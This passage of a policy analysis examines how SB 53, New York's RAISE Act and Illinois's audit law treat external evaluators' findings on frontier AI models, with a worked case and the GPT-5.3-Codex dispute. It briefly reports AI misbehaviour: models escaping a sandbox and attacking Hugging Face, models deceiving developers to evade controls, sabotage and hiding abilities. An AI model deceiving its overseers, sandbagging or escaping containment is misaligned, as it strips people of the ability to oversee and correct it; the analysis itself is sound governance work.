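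A developer also has some influence over whether it must produce a new report, because its framework must explain how it decides that a model has changed enough to need one. Gallagher, in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, describes a possible example from Google. On 12 February 2026, Google updated Deep Think, a reasoning mode of its Gemini 3 model. The new version scored 84.6% on a reasoning test, compared with 31.1% for Gemini 3 Pro. Google told the Midas Project, a watchdog group that tracks AI companies' safety promises, that its evaluations of the older model still applied. A week later, it released Gemini 3.1 Pro with a new model card. Gallagher suspects that Deep Think had already been running on the newer model, which is consistent with the timing but not proven by it.

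### What the state learns about internal use

Large frontier developers must also send the Office of Emergency Services, a state agency, summaries of "any assessment" of catastrophic risk from the internal use of their models. The summaries are due every three months unless the developer gives the office another reasonable schedule in writing.

"Any assessment" should include one by an outsider. For example, if an evaluator tested whether an unreleased model could escape the developer's control, the developer would have to summarise the result for the state, even if it never published that result. This duty applies before release, an advantage over a transparency report, which may come out on launch day. But the developer writes the summary, and SB 53 does not empower the office to demand the evaluator's own report. The office must restrict access to the summaries, and the public cannot obtain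 them under the state's freedom of information law.

The trial in the worked case would probably not reach the office by this route, because it measured what novices could do with the model, a risk that arises mainly from outside use.

The finding would not trigger an incident report either. A "critical safety incident" generally requires actual harm, or a model that deceives its developer to get around controls in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. According to KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*, SB 53 did not even require OpenAI to report its models' attack on Hugging Face. KQED attributes this partly to an exclusion for safety evaluations. The exclusion looks narrower than KQED suggests, since it covers only evaluations designed to elicit deception of the developer, but the attack may also have fallen outside the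 definition because it killed and injured nobody.

### How a developer's own words become binding

Only the Attorney General can sue for penalties when a large frontier developer fails to publish or send a compliant document, makes a prohibited misleading statement, fails to report an incident or does not comply with its own framework. The court can impose up to $1 million per violation, depending on severity.

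For the developer in the worked case, a $1 million penalty is about four hours of turnover. The total could be higher, because SB 53 does not explain how to count violations and one release might involve several. The penalty is still much less than the maximum EU fine of €60 million. SB 53 contains no power to stop a release, but it leaves other laws in place, so the Attorney General could seek a court order under one of those.

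The duty to comply with the framework gives an external finding its best chance of affecting a release, but only if the framework's wording allows it. Suppose a developer promises in its framework to add safeguards "if a model gives novices real help". The Attorney General could argue that the model did give such help and use the evaluator's trial as evidence. A court would then have to decide whether the model had crossed the threshold. Now suppose the promise applies "if we assess that a model gives novices real help", wording that at least one developer has used. The developer could reply that it assessed the model and concluded that it did not. The court might check that the assessment took place and followed the promised procedure, but it would have much less reason to substitute its own view.

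The developer chooses those two or three words, and its lawyers will probably notice that they could determine who makes the threshold judgment.

Developers can also put their more demanding promises in a document other than the framework SB 53 requires. Before the law took effect, Anthropic published a separate Frontier Compliance Framework to satisfy it. Gallagher describes this framework as much thinner than Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, with risk tiers but no binding safeguards attached to them. If so, the external reviews promised in that policy are not enforceable as part of Anthropic's SB 53 framework. Gallagher writes for the Midas Project's own publication and is not a neutral observer, but the incentive she describes is real, because companies have a reason to promise less when the law penalises broken promises.

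The ban on misleading statements is harder to avoid. A developer may not make a "materially false or misleading statement" about catastrophic risk from its models or how it manages that risk, whether the statement concerns a voluntary policy or the official framework. A large frontier developer also may not mislead people about its compliance with the framework.

The ban does not apply to a statement that was both made in good faith and reasonable in the circumstances. An executive who sincerely believed that a model was safe could still lose this protection if no reasonable person would have believed it after reading the evaluator's report. The exception covers only statements, and SB 53 has no similar exception for a developer that breaks its own framework after sincerely misreading it.

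Developers can redact published documents where necessary to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with another law. They must describe and justify each redaction as far as those concerns permit, and keep the full text for five years. A developer would find it difficult to redact the mere fact that an evaluator disagreed, since that is unlikely to be a trade secret. But the transparency report needs only a summary, so a developer can leave out most of the detail without redacting anything.

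SB 53 protects some of the people who might reveal an omission. If employees responsible for managing these risks have reasonable cause to believe a violation occurred, the developer may not stop them from telling the Attorney General or punish them for doing so. This protection does not cover external evaluators, because they are not employees. If an evaluator's contract forbids it to publish, the Attorney General may not learn of the omission until someone inside the company reports it.

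### The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex

A dispute over OpenAI's framework in February 2026 shows how hard it can be to establish a violation even when the relevant facts are public. OpenAI treated GPT-5.3-Codex as its first model at the High threshold for cybersecurity because it could not rule out that the model had reached it, though it had no definitive evidence. The Midas Project alleged that OpenAI's framework required safeguards at that level against misalignment (a model deceiving its developer, sabotaging research or hiding its abilities), and that OpenAI had released the model without them (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law*).

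OpenAI replied that it was confident it had complied with SB 53. It said these safeguards were needed only if a model combined High cybersecurity capability with long-range autonomy, meaning the ability to work independently over long periods. Its tests and internal experts, including its Safety Advisory Group, had found that the model lacked this autonomy.

The system card supports parts of both accounts. In a note, OpenAI calls the framework's wording "ambiguous" and concedes that it could suggest that High capability alone triggers the safeguards. OpenAI says it did not mean this and promises clearer wording. It also admits that it has no robust test for long-range autonomy and relies on proxies. It had been monitoring its internal use of the model, but it says this would not have been adequate protection against the internal risks in question.

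Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, wrote on X that the wording did not look ambiguous to him. Gallagher reports that two other commentators, Zvi Mowshowitz and Steven Adler, reached the same conclusion. OpenAI's concession strengthens their case, because a court would probably start with the published words rather than what the company meant by them. However, OpenAI disclosed its interpretation on the day of the release, which would help it show good faith and might reduce a penalty.

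Two external findings in the system card also bear on autonomy. Apollo warned that the gains it saw could reduce confidence in safety arguments "that rely primarily on inability", which is roughly the kind of argument OpenAI made. CAISI saw the model make progress over tens of hours. Neither finding is conclusive, because Apollo used short tasks and told the model to commit sabotage, and OpenAI does not state how much CAISI's experts guided the model. It would still be useful to know why OpenAI thought these results were compatible with its conclusion, but SB 53 does not require a developer to respond to its evaluators' findings.

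Nobody outside OpenAI had authority to resolve the disagreement before the release, though the Attorney General could have taken it to court afterwards. The Attorney General's office told Nolan that it was committed to enforcing the law, but would neither confirm nor deny an investigation. In July 2026, after the attack on Hugging Face, Fortune (2026) again reported that experts questioned whether OpenAI had properly implemented the same safeguards. In practice, OpenAI's interpretation prevailed for at least those five months.

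### What the developer could publish in the worked case

SB 53 lets the developer reject the evaluator's finding, but some ways of presenting that decision are riskier than others.

| What the developer publishes | Likely position under SB 53 |
|---|---|
| "An external evaluator concluded that the model crosses our threshold. We disagree, for these reasons." | Lawful, unless the framework promised to follow the evaluator or a court finds that the framework required safeguards |
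| "An external evaluator tested the model for biological risk," with no result | Incomplete if the trial formed part of the framework's assessments; possibly misleading in any case |
| "Testing found no significant effect on novices" | Probably misleading, because one of the two trials found a 25-point effect |
| "No third-party evaluators were involved" | False |

The second option is the most tempting and the hardest to judge. The transparency report must summarise the results of assessments "conducted pursuant to" the framework. If the framework describes how the developer uses outside evaluators for biology, the trial should count as one of these assessments. If the developer arranged the trial separately, it could argue that it only had to mention the evaluator's involvement.

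The developer would still have to avoid misleading people. Most readers who learned that an external evaluator had tested the model and that the developer considered it below the threshold would assume the evaluator had found nothing alarming. Omitting the result therefore makes a true statement misleading, and the result seems clearly material because it contradicts the developer's main safety claim. The developer could say that it left out the result in good faith because the evaluator had chosen its participants badly, but that is a better reason to distrust the trial than to withhold its result.

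Under SB 53, a developer that openly rejects an external finding faces some embarrassment but very little legal risk, whereas hiding the finding can be much riskier. A one-line reason for the rejection might be enough, since SB 53 does not require the detailed justification that signatories of the EU code must give the AI Office.

### The audit that California dropped

SB 53 nearly required annual third-party audits of whether developers complied with their own safety protocols. A California State Assembly committee added this requirement to the bill in July 2025, linking it to the California Report's advice on third-party assessment. The committee delayed the start until 2030 so that the young AI auditing industry could grow enough to meet demand.

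By September, the bill no longer required audits. A later California State Assembly analysis lists their removal among several changes made to address opponents' concerns. Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote the bill, told KQED that he had worked hard with the governor to produce a meaningful law that the governor would sign, and that he still considered it strong.

The lost audit would have helped more with some of the problems above than with others. An auditor could have read the GPT-5.3-Codex records and given an independent opinion on whether OpenAI had kept its promise. In the worked case, an auditor might have noticed that the developer's report omitted a contrary trial. But a compliance audit would not have required anyone to decide whether the evaluator was right, and because it was annual, it could have come many months after a release.

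### New York's narrower final law

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education Act, or RAISE Act, takes effect on 1 January 2027. At first it differed much more from the California model. The original text, in the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, included rules for redacting an "audit report". The version the governor signed in December 2025, reproduced in AGORA's *New York A6453 (RAISE Act)* (2025), no longer mentioned audits, but it prohibited a large developer from deploying a frontier model "if doing so would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm". Critical harm meant at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage, from causes such as a biological weapon.

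That prohibition never took effect. The governor signed a replacement on 27 March 2026, according to Pozza, Scott and White (2026), in *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The replacement, the New York State Senate's *Senate Bill 8828* (2026), follows SB 53 closely. It also keeps several provisions of the earlier version, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026).

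| | California's SB 53 | RAISE Act as signed in December 2025 | RAISE Act as amended |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compulsory external assessment | No | No | No |
| Bar on dangerous releases | No | Yes, for an unreasonable risk of critical harm | No |
| Records | Unredacted documents for five years | Test records detailed enough for third parties to repeat the tests | Unredacted documents for five years |
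| Misleading disclosure | False or misleading statements, with a good-faith exception | Knowingly false or materially misleading statements or omissions | Same as California |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $10 million, then $30 million for later violations | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
| Court order provided for in the act | No | Yes | No |

The December version would have given the evaluator's finding much more formal weight. The developer would still have made the first decision, but the Attorney General could have asked a court to stop the release because the risk was unreasonable. The 25-point result would have been important evidence, and the developer's records would have let another team repeat its trial. The developer's own threshold would have mattered much less, because the statute set the test. A court might have struggled with the biology,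 and "unreasonable" is not much more precise than "real help". But if the state had sued, the court would have made the final decision instead of the developer.

New York's amended act requires a developer to describe "in detail" how it "handles" the use of third parties, which is slightly stronger than California's wording, how it "approaches" them. A vague sentence about considering outside help case by case would be more vulnerable to challenge in New York, but a detailed account of why the developer relies on its own staff would probably still comply. The transparency report clause on the extent of third-party involvement is the same in both states, so a developer can still answer "none".

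New York also creates a dedicated office within its Department of Financial Services. Large frontier developers may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state without filing a disclosure statement with this office, and the penalty for not filing is $1,000 a day. The statement mainly covers the company's identity, owners and contacts, and the act does not tell the office to judge whether a model is safe.

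The office's power to make rules could matter more. The office can consider additional reporting or publication requirements if they would promote safety and transparency. It could plausibly use this power to make developers publish their evaluators' conclusions and explain any disagreement. Requiring an evaluation would be a bigger step, because the power refers to information, not testing.

### The case for requiring outside assessment

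*Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment report by lead author Scott Singer, Ziosi and several others, defends the basic design of SB 53. Lawmakers who act too early may entrench rules that do not work, but waiting leaves people exposed to serious risks. SB 53 is meant to produce evidence for better rules later. It relies on companies to design their own risk management and disclose the evidence behind it, and on public bodies to verify the companies' claims.

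The second half of that description seems generous. The Attorney General can punish a false claim but has to discover it first, and SB 53 does not expressly empower any state body to test a model or commission an evaluator. Ziosi and her co-authors say that California needs to strengthen its evaluation and assessment system and make sure that the government hears about serious incidents. Because Singer also co-wrote the California Report, their admission that its approach needs more verification deserves more attention than their general support for it, which is unsurprising.

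Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025) argues that, without a strong requirement for third-party verification, the state may enforce SB 53 only in fairly egregious cases. It quotes the California Report's warning that "transparency alone is insufficient", which drew on the tobacco industry's history of distorting public understanding of the evidence. The GPT-5.3-Codex dispute supports this argument. The Midas Project could make its allegation largely because OpenAI had published an awkward note about its own framework, and a less candid company would have given its critics less evidence.

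The main practical objection is that there may not be enough competent auditors, which is why the Assembly committee chose 2030. A shortage is a better reason to phase in a requirement than to have none. Illinois has since enacted an annual audit, and California has moved towards separate rules for AI auditors. Dean Ball, an AI policy analyst who advised on the Carnegie report and has since joined OpenAI, has a more fundamental objection. According to Gallagher's summary, he thinks the technology is changing too quickly for lawmakers to define the best standards, so SB 53 is arguably stronger for not prescribing them. He may well be right about technical standards, but a legislature could require an outside evaluation without prescribing the tests, as the EU code mostly does.

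Gallagher supports independent verification but doubts that audits would achieve much if companies keep writing the rules they are audited against. An auditor checking Anthropic against its thin compliance framework would probably find the company compliant. She would prefer an expert body to write minimum standards under government supervision, as happens in financial accounting.

Two bills before the New York legislature would add third-party verification of compliance with the RAISE Act's transparency and safety requirements. Senator Andrew Gounardes, who also introduced the March amendment, proposed *Senate Bill 10373* (New York State Senate, 2026) in May, and *Assembly Bill 11636* (New York State Assembly, 2026) followed in July. In August 2026, OpenAI asked California to add rules to SB 53, according to *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*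 (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026).

A compliance check like the one proposed in New York would make it riskier for the developer in the worked case to leave out the evaluator's result. But if the developer published the result and rejected it, the verifier could confirm that the developer had made every required disclosure, and the model could stay on sale.

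## The annual compliance audit in Illinois

Illinois is the first US state to require an outside auditor to check large frontier developers every year. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315), which Governor JB Pritzker signed on 6 July 2026, repeats most of California's disclosure duties and adds the kind of audit that California dropped. Under the Act, an auditor can report that a developer broke a promise in its safety framework, but will rarely have grounds to report that a threshold judgment was wrong.

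### When the duties begin

The Act's final section sets a general effective date of 1 January 2027, which applies unless a provision has its own date. Law firms have given their clients two different accounts, and neither is quite right. Cooley gives 1 January 2028 for the whole law. DLA Piper's *The Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (2026) gives 1 January 2027 and mentions a later start only for the audit.

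| Duty | Start | Source of the date |
|---|---|---|
| Filing a disclosure statement with the state | 1 January 2027 | Section 18 |
| Transparency reports | 1 January 2027 | General date |
| Ban on misleading statements about risk | 1 January 2027 | General date |
| Publishing and following a safety framework | 1 January 2028 | Section 10(a) |
| Annual audit | 1 January 2028, or 90 days after the developer first qualifies as large, if later | Section 10(d) |

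From 2027, transparency reports must summarise risk assessments that the developer conducted under its framework, but Illinois does not require a framework until 2028. An argument that a developer has nothing to summarise in the first year would seem weak, because the Act's definition of a framework would also cover one that the developer wrote for California. The duty to disclose how far third-party evaluators were involved does not depend on a framework.

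The developer in the worked case already qualifies as large, so its audit duty starts on 1 January 2028. A company whose revenue first passed $500 million in 2028 would qualify on 1 January 2029 if it had trained a large enough model, and would have until 1 April.

The Act requires a developer to "annually retain" an auditor but sets no deadline for the auditor to finish. An auditor working in January 2028 would have only a few days of compliance with the framework to examine, so developers have a good reason to wait. If a developer hired its auditor in December 2028 and the work took six months, the public might not read about a January 2028 release until July 2029.

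### Hiring the auditor

The developer chooses and pays its auditor, and does not need state approval for its choice. The Act does not set up a register of auditors, though California has since begun to set one up.

An auditor must have "demonstrated competence", including experience employing or contracting with people who have technical expertise in frontier model safety. An accounting firm could therefore qualify by hiring such people. In *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026), Latham & Watkins expects few candidates at first, because financial auditors may not know enough about AI safety and safety researchers may never have done a formal audit.

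Legislators added this rule late. At a committee hearing on 13 May 2026, the Senate's Republican leader, John Curran, said that nothing in the bill would stop his next-door neighbour from being an auditor, according to CNHI's *Illinois bill regulating powerful AI models advances*. Legislators amended the bill the following week to specify who could conduct the audit and what the report should contain.

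Neither the developer nor the auditor may have a financial interest in the other, and the developer may not make any payment depend on the audit's result. The first rule clearly excludes an auditor that owns shares in the developer. It is less clear whether the rule excludes a consulting firm that earns far more from promoting the developer's products than from auditing it, because the Act does not define "financial interest". An auditor could also hope that the developer will hire it again next year, and the Act does not require developers to change auditors.

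The Act does not expressly stop a developer from hiring the same organisation to test its model and later audit its compliance. In the worked case, the evaluator could audit how the developer treated the evaluator's own finding. The audit must be independent and follow "generally accepted auditing standards", which normally discourage auditors from reviewing their own work, so a careful developer would hire a different organisation for the audit.

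### What the auditor sees and what it reports

The auditor has a right to all materials "reasonably necessary" for the audit, including the full text of anything the developer published with redactions. In the worked case, these materials should include the evaluator's report, the data from both trials and the minutes of the meeting that approved the release. The developer can require the auditor to read them on its own premises and can restrict copying and note-taking.

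The Act does not mention access to the model. An auditor could argue that it needs to use the model to check, for example, whether a promised filter is switched on. Repeating a biology trial would be much harder to justify, because the auditor can establish whether the developer followed its procedure without knowing how dangerous the model is.

The auditor's report must contain:

- whether the developer has substantially complied with Section 10 of the Act;
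- any material deviations, the reasons for them and recommendations;
- a detailed assessment of the developer's internal controls;
- the audit's methods and the kind of information the auditor reviewed;
- the names of the people involved, their conflicts of interest and the lead auditor's signature.

Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy on its website. It must also send the redacted copy to the Attorney General and to the Illinois Emergency Management Agency and Office of Homeland Security, which administers the Act. The developer makes the redactions itself, on the same grounds as in California. It must keep the full report for as long as it deploys a frontier model and for five years afterwards.

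DLA Piper notes that no state body has an explicit right to the unredacted report. But the Act exempts any unredacted copy in the state's possession from freedom of information requests, so legislators apparently expected the state to obtain some. The state could perhaps obtain a copy through a lawsuit.

### Whether the audit reaches the threshold judgment

Law firms also describe the audit's scope differently. Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, say it covers the Act's obligations in general. DLA Piper limits it to the framework requirements, as does Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*. Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* (2026) departs furthest from the Act's text, describing audits as "examining model risks and mitigations".

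The audit covers compliance with "this Section" of the Act, meaning Section 10, which deals with the framework, transparency reports, summaries of risks from internal use, and misleading statements. The auditor does not have to check incident reporting, the disclosure statement or whistleblower protection, because these are in other sections.

Section 10 requires a developer to describe how it approaches "defining and assessing thresholds" and then to comply with that description. It does not require the developer's threshold judgment to be correct. Only the procedure is clearly part of the Illinois audit. An auditor could use emails and minutes to check whether the people who approved the release had received the evaluator's report and followed the steps in the framework. To check the judgment itself, the auditor would have to determine whether the model gives novices real help, which would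 take expertise in biology, probably a new trial, and a view on how much help counts as real.

Cooley takes a broader view, writing that AI audits involve "evaluating and substantiating judgments about model safety and catastrophic risks". The Act offers some support for this, because Illinois can accept compliance with a federal regime instead of its own only if that regime requires equivalent audits of the developer's "assessment of catastrophic risks and critical safety incident reporting". Legislators may therefore have thought that their own audit covered risk assessments. But the phrase also includes incident reporting, which is outside Section 10, so it is a poor guide to what the Illinois audit covers. Auditing an assessment can also mean checking how the developer carried it out.

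The auditor has more discretion in reviewing internal controls, which the Act does not define. The review must, however, cover how the developer appoints and empowers the senior staff responsible. Latham & Watkins suggests that controls could include a chief AI safety officer, board oversight and written procedures for escalating problems. In the worked case, the auditor could report that the executive who rejected the evaluator's finding was also responsible for meeting the launch date, or that nobody on the release committee knew any biology. Either would be a good reason to doubt the judgment, although the auditor would not have found it wrong.

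The ban on misleading statements brings the auditor closest to the judgment itself. If the developer announced that its model "does not cross our biology threshold", the auditor would have to consider whether the announcement was misleading and, if so, whether the developer had made it in good faith and on reasonable grounds. This would almost certainly require looking at the two trials. But the trials were small and may not conflict, so the auditor could disagree with the developer and still find its statement reasonable. A finding against the developer would be more likely if the evidence were overwhelming or the developer had hidden the evaluator's result.

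### The worked case under two frameworks

Suppose that the developer releases its model in March 2028 without extra safeguards, after the evaluator has reported that the model crosses the biology threshold. The developer's framework contains this invented promise:

> We will consider the findings of external evaluators when we determine whether a model has crossed a threshold.

The auditor reads in the minutes that the release committee received the evaluator's report nine days before the release, discussed it for an hour and gave it little weight because of doubts about the participants. The auditor may find these doubts unconvincing, since the two control groups scored the same, but would still have to report that the developer had kept its promise, because the committee did consider the finding. The auditor could report a deviation only if the committee had never seen the report or had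 plainly ignored it.

Now suppose that everything happened in the same way, but the framework contained a different promise:

> If an external evaluator reports that a model has crossed a threshold, we will apply that threshold's safeguards before releasing the model.

The auditor has to establish that the evaluator reported that the model crossed the threshold and that the developer released it without the safeguards. Both facts are in the records, so the auditor would report a material deviation without forming an opinion about biology. The report could include the complaint about the participants as the developer's reason for deviating, but this would not change the finding.

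Under the second promise, the evaluator makes the threshold judgment, but only because the developer chose this arrangement. The developer could reverse that choice by changing its framework, and would have 30 days to publish the change, as in California. If it changed the framework after receiving the finding and released the model before publishing the change, the auditor could argue that the published promise still applied. That seems the better reading, since the Act requires developers to publish the framework they follow, but the Act does not address the point directly. A developer that published the change before releasing the model would be much less exposed to this argument.

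A promise about uncertainty would produce a third result. The table compares it with the other two.

| What the developer promises | What the auditor checks | Likely finding in the worked case |
|---|---|---|
| To consider external findings | Whether the committee received and discussed them | Compliance |
| To treat a threshold as crossed unless tests rule it out | Whether the tests could rule it out | Probably a material deviation, since the developer's own interval reached 19 points |
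| To add safeguards if an evaluator reports a crossing | What the evaluator reported and which safeguards were in place | Material deviation |

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026 to explain how the company meets its legal duties, is closest to the first. Under this framework, OpenAI takes "resource-intensive third party evaluations" into account but decides on thresholds by the same "holistic judgment" as under its Preparedness Framework. An auditor could check whether OpenAI looked at the evaluations but would have trouble showing that OpenAI had failed to make a holistic judgment.

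Other parts of the document are easier to audit. OpenAI writes that it records why it considers a model's risks acceptable, so an auditor can ask for that record. It also writes that it has treated models as crossing a threshold when it could not rule out that they had. This would be a demanding rule, but OpenAI presents it as an example of past caution and does not promise to do it every time.

If two developers ran the same trials on the same model and released it in the same way, the one with the vaguer promise would get the better audit report. California's law already gives developers an incentive to promise less, and the audit adds to it. Levi and colleagues suggest that developers consider a trial audit before the audit requirement takes effect, so they can find and fix problems. A developer that discovered it was breaking a promise could reword the promise instead of improving its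 safeguards.

### What follows an adverse report

An adverse report has no automatic legal consequence apart from publication. The developer does not have to follow the auditor's recommendations or reply to them. It would struggle to redact the bare fact of a deviation, so customers, journalists and the Attorney General would probably learn of it.

Only the Attorney General can sue for the main penalties, which are up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for each later one. For the developer in the worked case, $3 million is about half a day's turnover. The grounds are the same as in California, plus failure to have an independent audit. The Attorney General would have to prove one of these grounds in court. The auditor's opinion would not bind the judge, but it would be useful evidence. Cooley warns developers that an audit report could become a "roadmap" for regulators.

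The Attorney General could sue the developer for not complying with its framework if it had made the second promise. With the first promise, the audit would have found no grounds for a suit unless the developer had also misled the public.

Neither an adverse report nor a lawsuit under the Act would stop a release. Like New York, Illinois forbids large developers from operating a frontier model in the state without a current disclosure statement, but an adverse report does not invalidate that statement. As in California, the Attorney General could still seek a court order under another law.

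The audit would usually come too late to affect a release. Leading developers release new or updated models every few weeks. At one release every six weeks, an annual audit would cover eight or nine models, and the Act does not require the auditor to examine each one. By the time the auditor reported on the model in the worked case, the developer might have replaced it several times. The finding could still improve how the developer handled the next evaluation, which is probably the most an annual audit can achieve.

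### Support for the law and objections to it

LegiScan's *IL SB0315* records votes on the bill of 52 to 5 in the Senate and 110 to 0 in the House. OpenAI and Anthropic testified in favour, and Anthropic was among those who recommended or requested the May amendments.

OpenAI's support fits the narrow reading of the audit. In *The US is advancing AI safety through state and federal action*, Lehane (2026), the company's chief global affairs officer, describes the Illinois contribution as "independent verification of key disclosures". He wants federal experts to test the most advanced models and does not want states to conduct "highly technical reviews". OpenAI also has a strategic interest in similar state laws. According to the Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), OpenAI's federal blueprint would write the laws of California, New York and Illinois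 into federal law and then prevent states from making their own. OpenAI's support is still meaningful, because the audit will cost it money and open its records to an outsider. But an auditor who checks a company against its own framework is less of a threat when the company reserves a "holistic judgment" for itself.

Several technology trade groups opposed the bill. Ninia Linero of TechNet told senators that it would require private actors to make "highly subjective determinations" without national standards or certifications. NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Show Your Work* (2026) argues that the audit is fairly modest, because it checks a developer against its own framework and does not evaluate the model's capabilities or whether its safeguards are adequate. This answers most of the objection, though auditors will still have to decide what counts as "substantial" compliance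 or a good internal control. The audit's narrow scope also leaves the hardest question, whether the safeguards are adequate, to the developer.

Other opponents argued that the requirement was premature because there were no certified auditors or settled methods. The centre replies that the deadline, which the amendments moved from 2027 to 2028, leaves time to develop both, and that a legal duty will create demand for the work. A year and a half is not long to build a profession, but the first audits can be useful without being very sophisticated. For example, auditors can already check whether a committee read a report.

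The audit applies only to developers with group revenue above $500 million, few of which would lack lawyers. Even a $1 million audit would cost such a company at most 0.2% of its annual revenue. Jeremy Kudon of the American Innovators Network, a coalition of startups and small AI companies, nevertheless called the audits an "expensive requirement" for startups with few or no lawyers. His related worry about companies that adapt other people's models is more plausible. The operation count includes the original training, so a small company that fine-tuned a very large open model might have to publish basic transparency reports, but it would not need an auditor.

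He also complained that the audit broke with the plan for three states to follow the same framework. The audit does depart from that plan, but a developer can satisfy Illinois without doing anything that California or New York forbids. Lehane now lists independent audits among the core elements he wants other states to copy.

Some supporters think the law's requirements are too weak. Jonathan Iwry, a fellow at the University of Pennsylvania's Wharton Accountable AI Lab, told Capitol News Illinois that modest standards could become locked in as the long-term norm. The NYU Stern centre points out that auditors cannot meaningfully check promises such as "we may also solicit external expert input". It suggests that the Illinois agency issue non-binding guidance on what makes an audit adequate, and that other states set standards for the frameworks themselves. The second suggestion would do more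 to make developers act on external findings, because a state could require every framework to specify what the developer must do when an evaluator reports that a threshold has been crossed. Better guidance would not help an auditor faced with a promise to "consider" a report.

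## California's rules for AI auditors and the legal effect of their reports

Illinois requires large frontier developers to hire an auditor but sets only brief rules on who may do the work. In California, Governor Gavin Newsom signed two laws on 9 September 2026 that regulate AI auditors but do not require developers to hire one. AB 1405 requires auditors to register with the state. SB 813 creates a voluntary credential for auditors with expertise in assessing AI risks, and calls the holders independent verification organizations. An audit's formal weight under the two laws comes mainly from one sentence in SB 813 about lawsuits.

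### Registration under AB 1405

From 1 January 2029, nobody in California may offer, sell or conduct a "covered AI audit" without registering with the state's Government Operations Agency. A law firm's summary on Mondaq defines such an audit as a check of the internal controls, processes or systems that a company needs to comply with state law. An audit of whether a developer follows the safety framework it published under SB 53 would clearly count. The biology trial in the worked case probably would not, because it tested only the model. Evaluators who only test models may therefore never have to register.

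A registered auditor may not:

- take on an audit if it has a financial, business, employment or other interest that is reasonably likely to impair its objectivity;
- evaluate its own earlier work;
- assign anyone who, in the previous 12 months, held material responsibility at the audited company for the subject of the audit;
- seek or accept a job with the company while taking part in the audit.

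The 12-month bar applies to individuals and depends on the work they did. Someone who ran a developer's biology safeguards until March could not audit those safeguards that December, but might be able to audit the developer's cybersecurity. The ban on evaluating earlier work would probably stop the evaluator in the worked case from auditing how the developer treated the evaluator's finding. The Illinois law does not expressly forbid such an audit.

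An earlier version of the bill would have barred auditors from working for a client for 12 months after an audit, according to the official digests in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026). Under the enacted rule, an auditor could sign a favourable report and start negotiating for a job at the same company a few days later. The general rule on interests might apply to an auditor who had planned this all along, but the plan would be hard to prove.

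The auditor's report must cover the audit's scope, objectives, results and limitations, and whether the company adhered to its internal safety standards. It must also include supporting documentation and propose remedies for any deficiencies. The auditor signs and dates a statement that the audit complied with AB 1405, and keeps the report and supporting documents for at least ten years.

Anyone can report a registered auditor's misconduct to the agency, which can investigate, remove the auditor from the register and refer the case to the Attorney General. Licensed accountants are exempt from some independence and reporting rules if they meet certain conditions, and the state's accountancy board investigates complaints against them.

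### The credential under SB 813

SB 813 takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to Sen. Jerry McNerney's office. The Government Operations Agency grants the credential and has until 1 January 2028 to publish the criteria, according to the statute as reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026). Applicants must submit their qualifications and the benchmarks, metrics and methods they propose to use. The agency must consider at least whether an applicant can assess the risks of AI systems, has staff with enough technical expertise, manages its conflicts of interest and stays independent of the companies it assesses. Because the statute only requires the agency to consider these factors, the agency can decide how strict to be.

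California's wording on independence is close to the EU code's but omits the code's bar on financial dependence. An organisation that earned nearly all its income from one developer might therefore qualify in California if it could show that the money did not affect its judgment. Auditors may accept payment at "reasonable market rates", but not on terms that depend on the result.

The agency must also write procedures for suspending or ending a credential. The procedures must consider failures to follow appropriate standards, material misrepresentations, conflicts of interest, poor documentation, cybersecurity lapses, and conduct that casts doubt on the organisation's integrity, objectivity or competence. The list does not include wrong conclusions about a model, though a bad enough mistake could cast doubt on competence. This seems sensible, because an organisation that could lose its credential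 over one honest error would have a reason to fail every doubtful model.

Each verification organization must report annually to the agency and the legislature on its methods and on any changes to its governance, funding or application details, but the report does not have to include its findings. The state could therefore credential an organization and receive its annual reports without learning that the organization had judged a model dangerous.

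The statute is also slightly inconsistent about who can apply. It defines a verification organization as a type of AI auditor, meaning someone who audits compliance, but later lets such an organization register without conducting compliance audits. The better reading is probably that a body that only tests models, like the evaluator in the worked case, can hold the credential.

California's SB 813 expressly does not make an audit a condition of developing, deploying or operating a model. The "new audit requirements" that Fox-Sowell (2026) mentions in *Newsom signs legislation establishing framework for third party AI auditors* apply to the auditors. In July 2026, the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis, *SB 813* (2026), noted that legislators had repeatedly tried to make independent AI audits compulsory but had not yet enacted any such requirement.

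### What an audit is worth in court

California's rules cover lawsuits claiming that the development, modification or use of an AI model caused harm. If the defendant's model or system has had an audit "in accordance with a standard identified under this chapter", that fact is "relevant to, but not conclusive of, the action".

This is weaker than a presumption. In a negligence case, the developer can offer the audit as evidence that it took reasonable care, and the judge or jury decides how much the audit proves. California courts already tend to treat compliance with industry standards similarly, so the sentence may add little to the value of a good audit. It mainly makes it harder for a plaintiff to argue that the jury should not hear about the audit. The law firm on Mondaq finds the sentence's exact meaning unclear and suggests that courts may treat an audit as a mitigating factor.

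Read literally, the sentence covers even an audit that the developer failed, because it refers to the fact of an audit and not to its result. A developer that failed might want to tell the jury only that the audit took place, but the plaintiff's lawyer would presumably ask what the auditor found.

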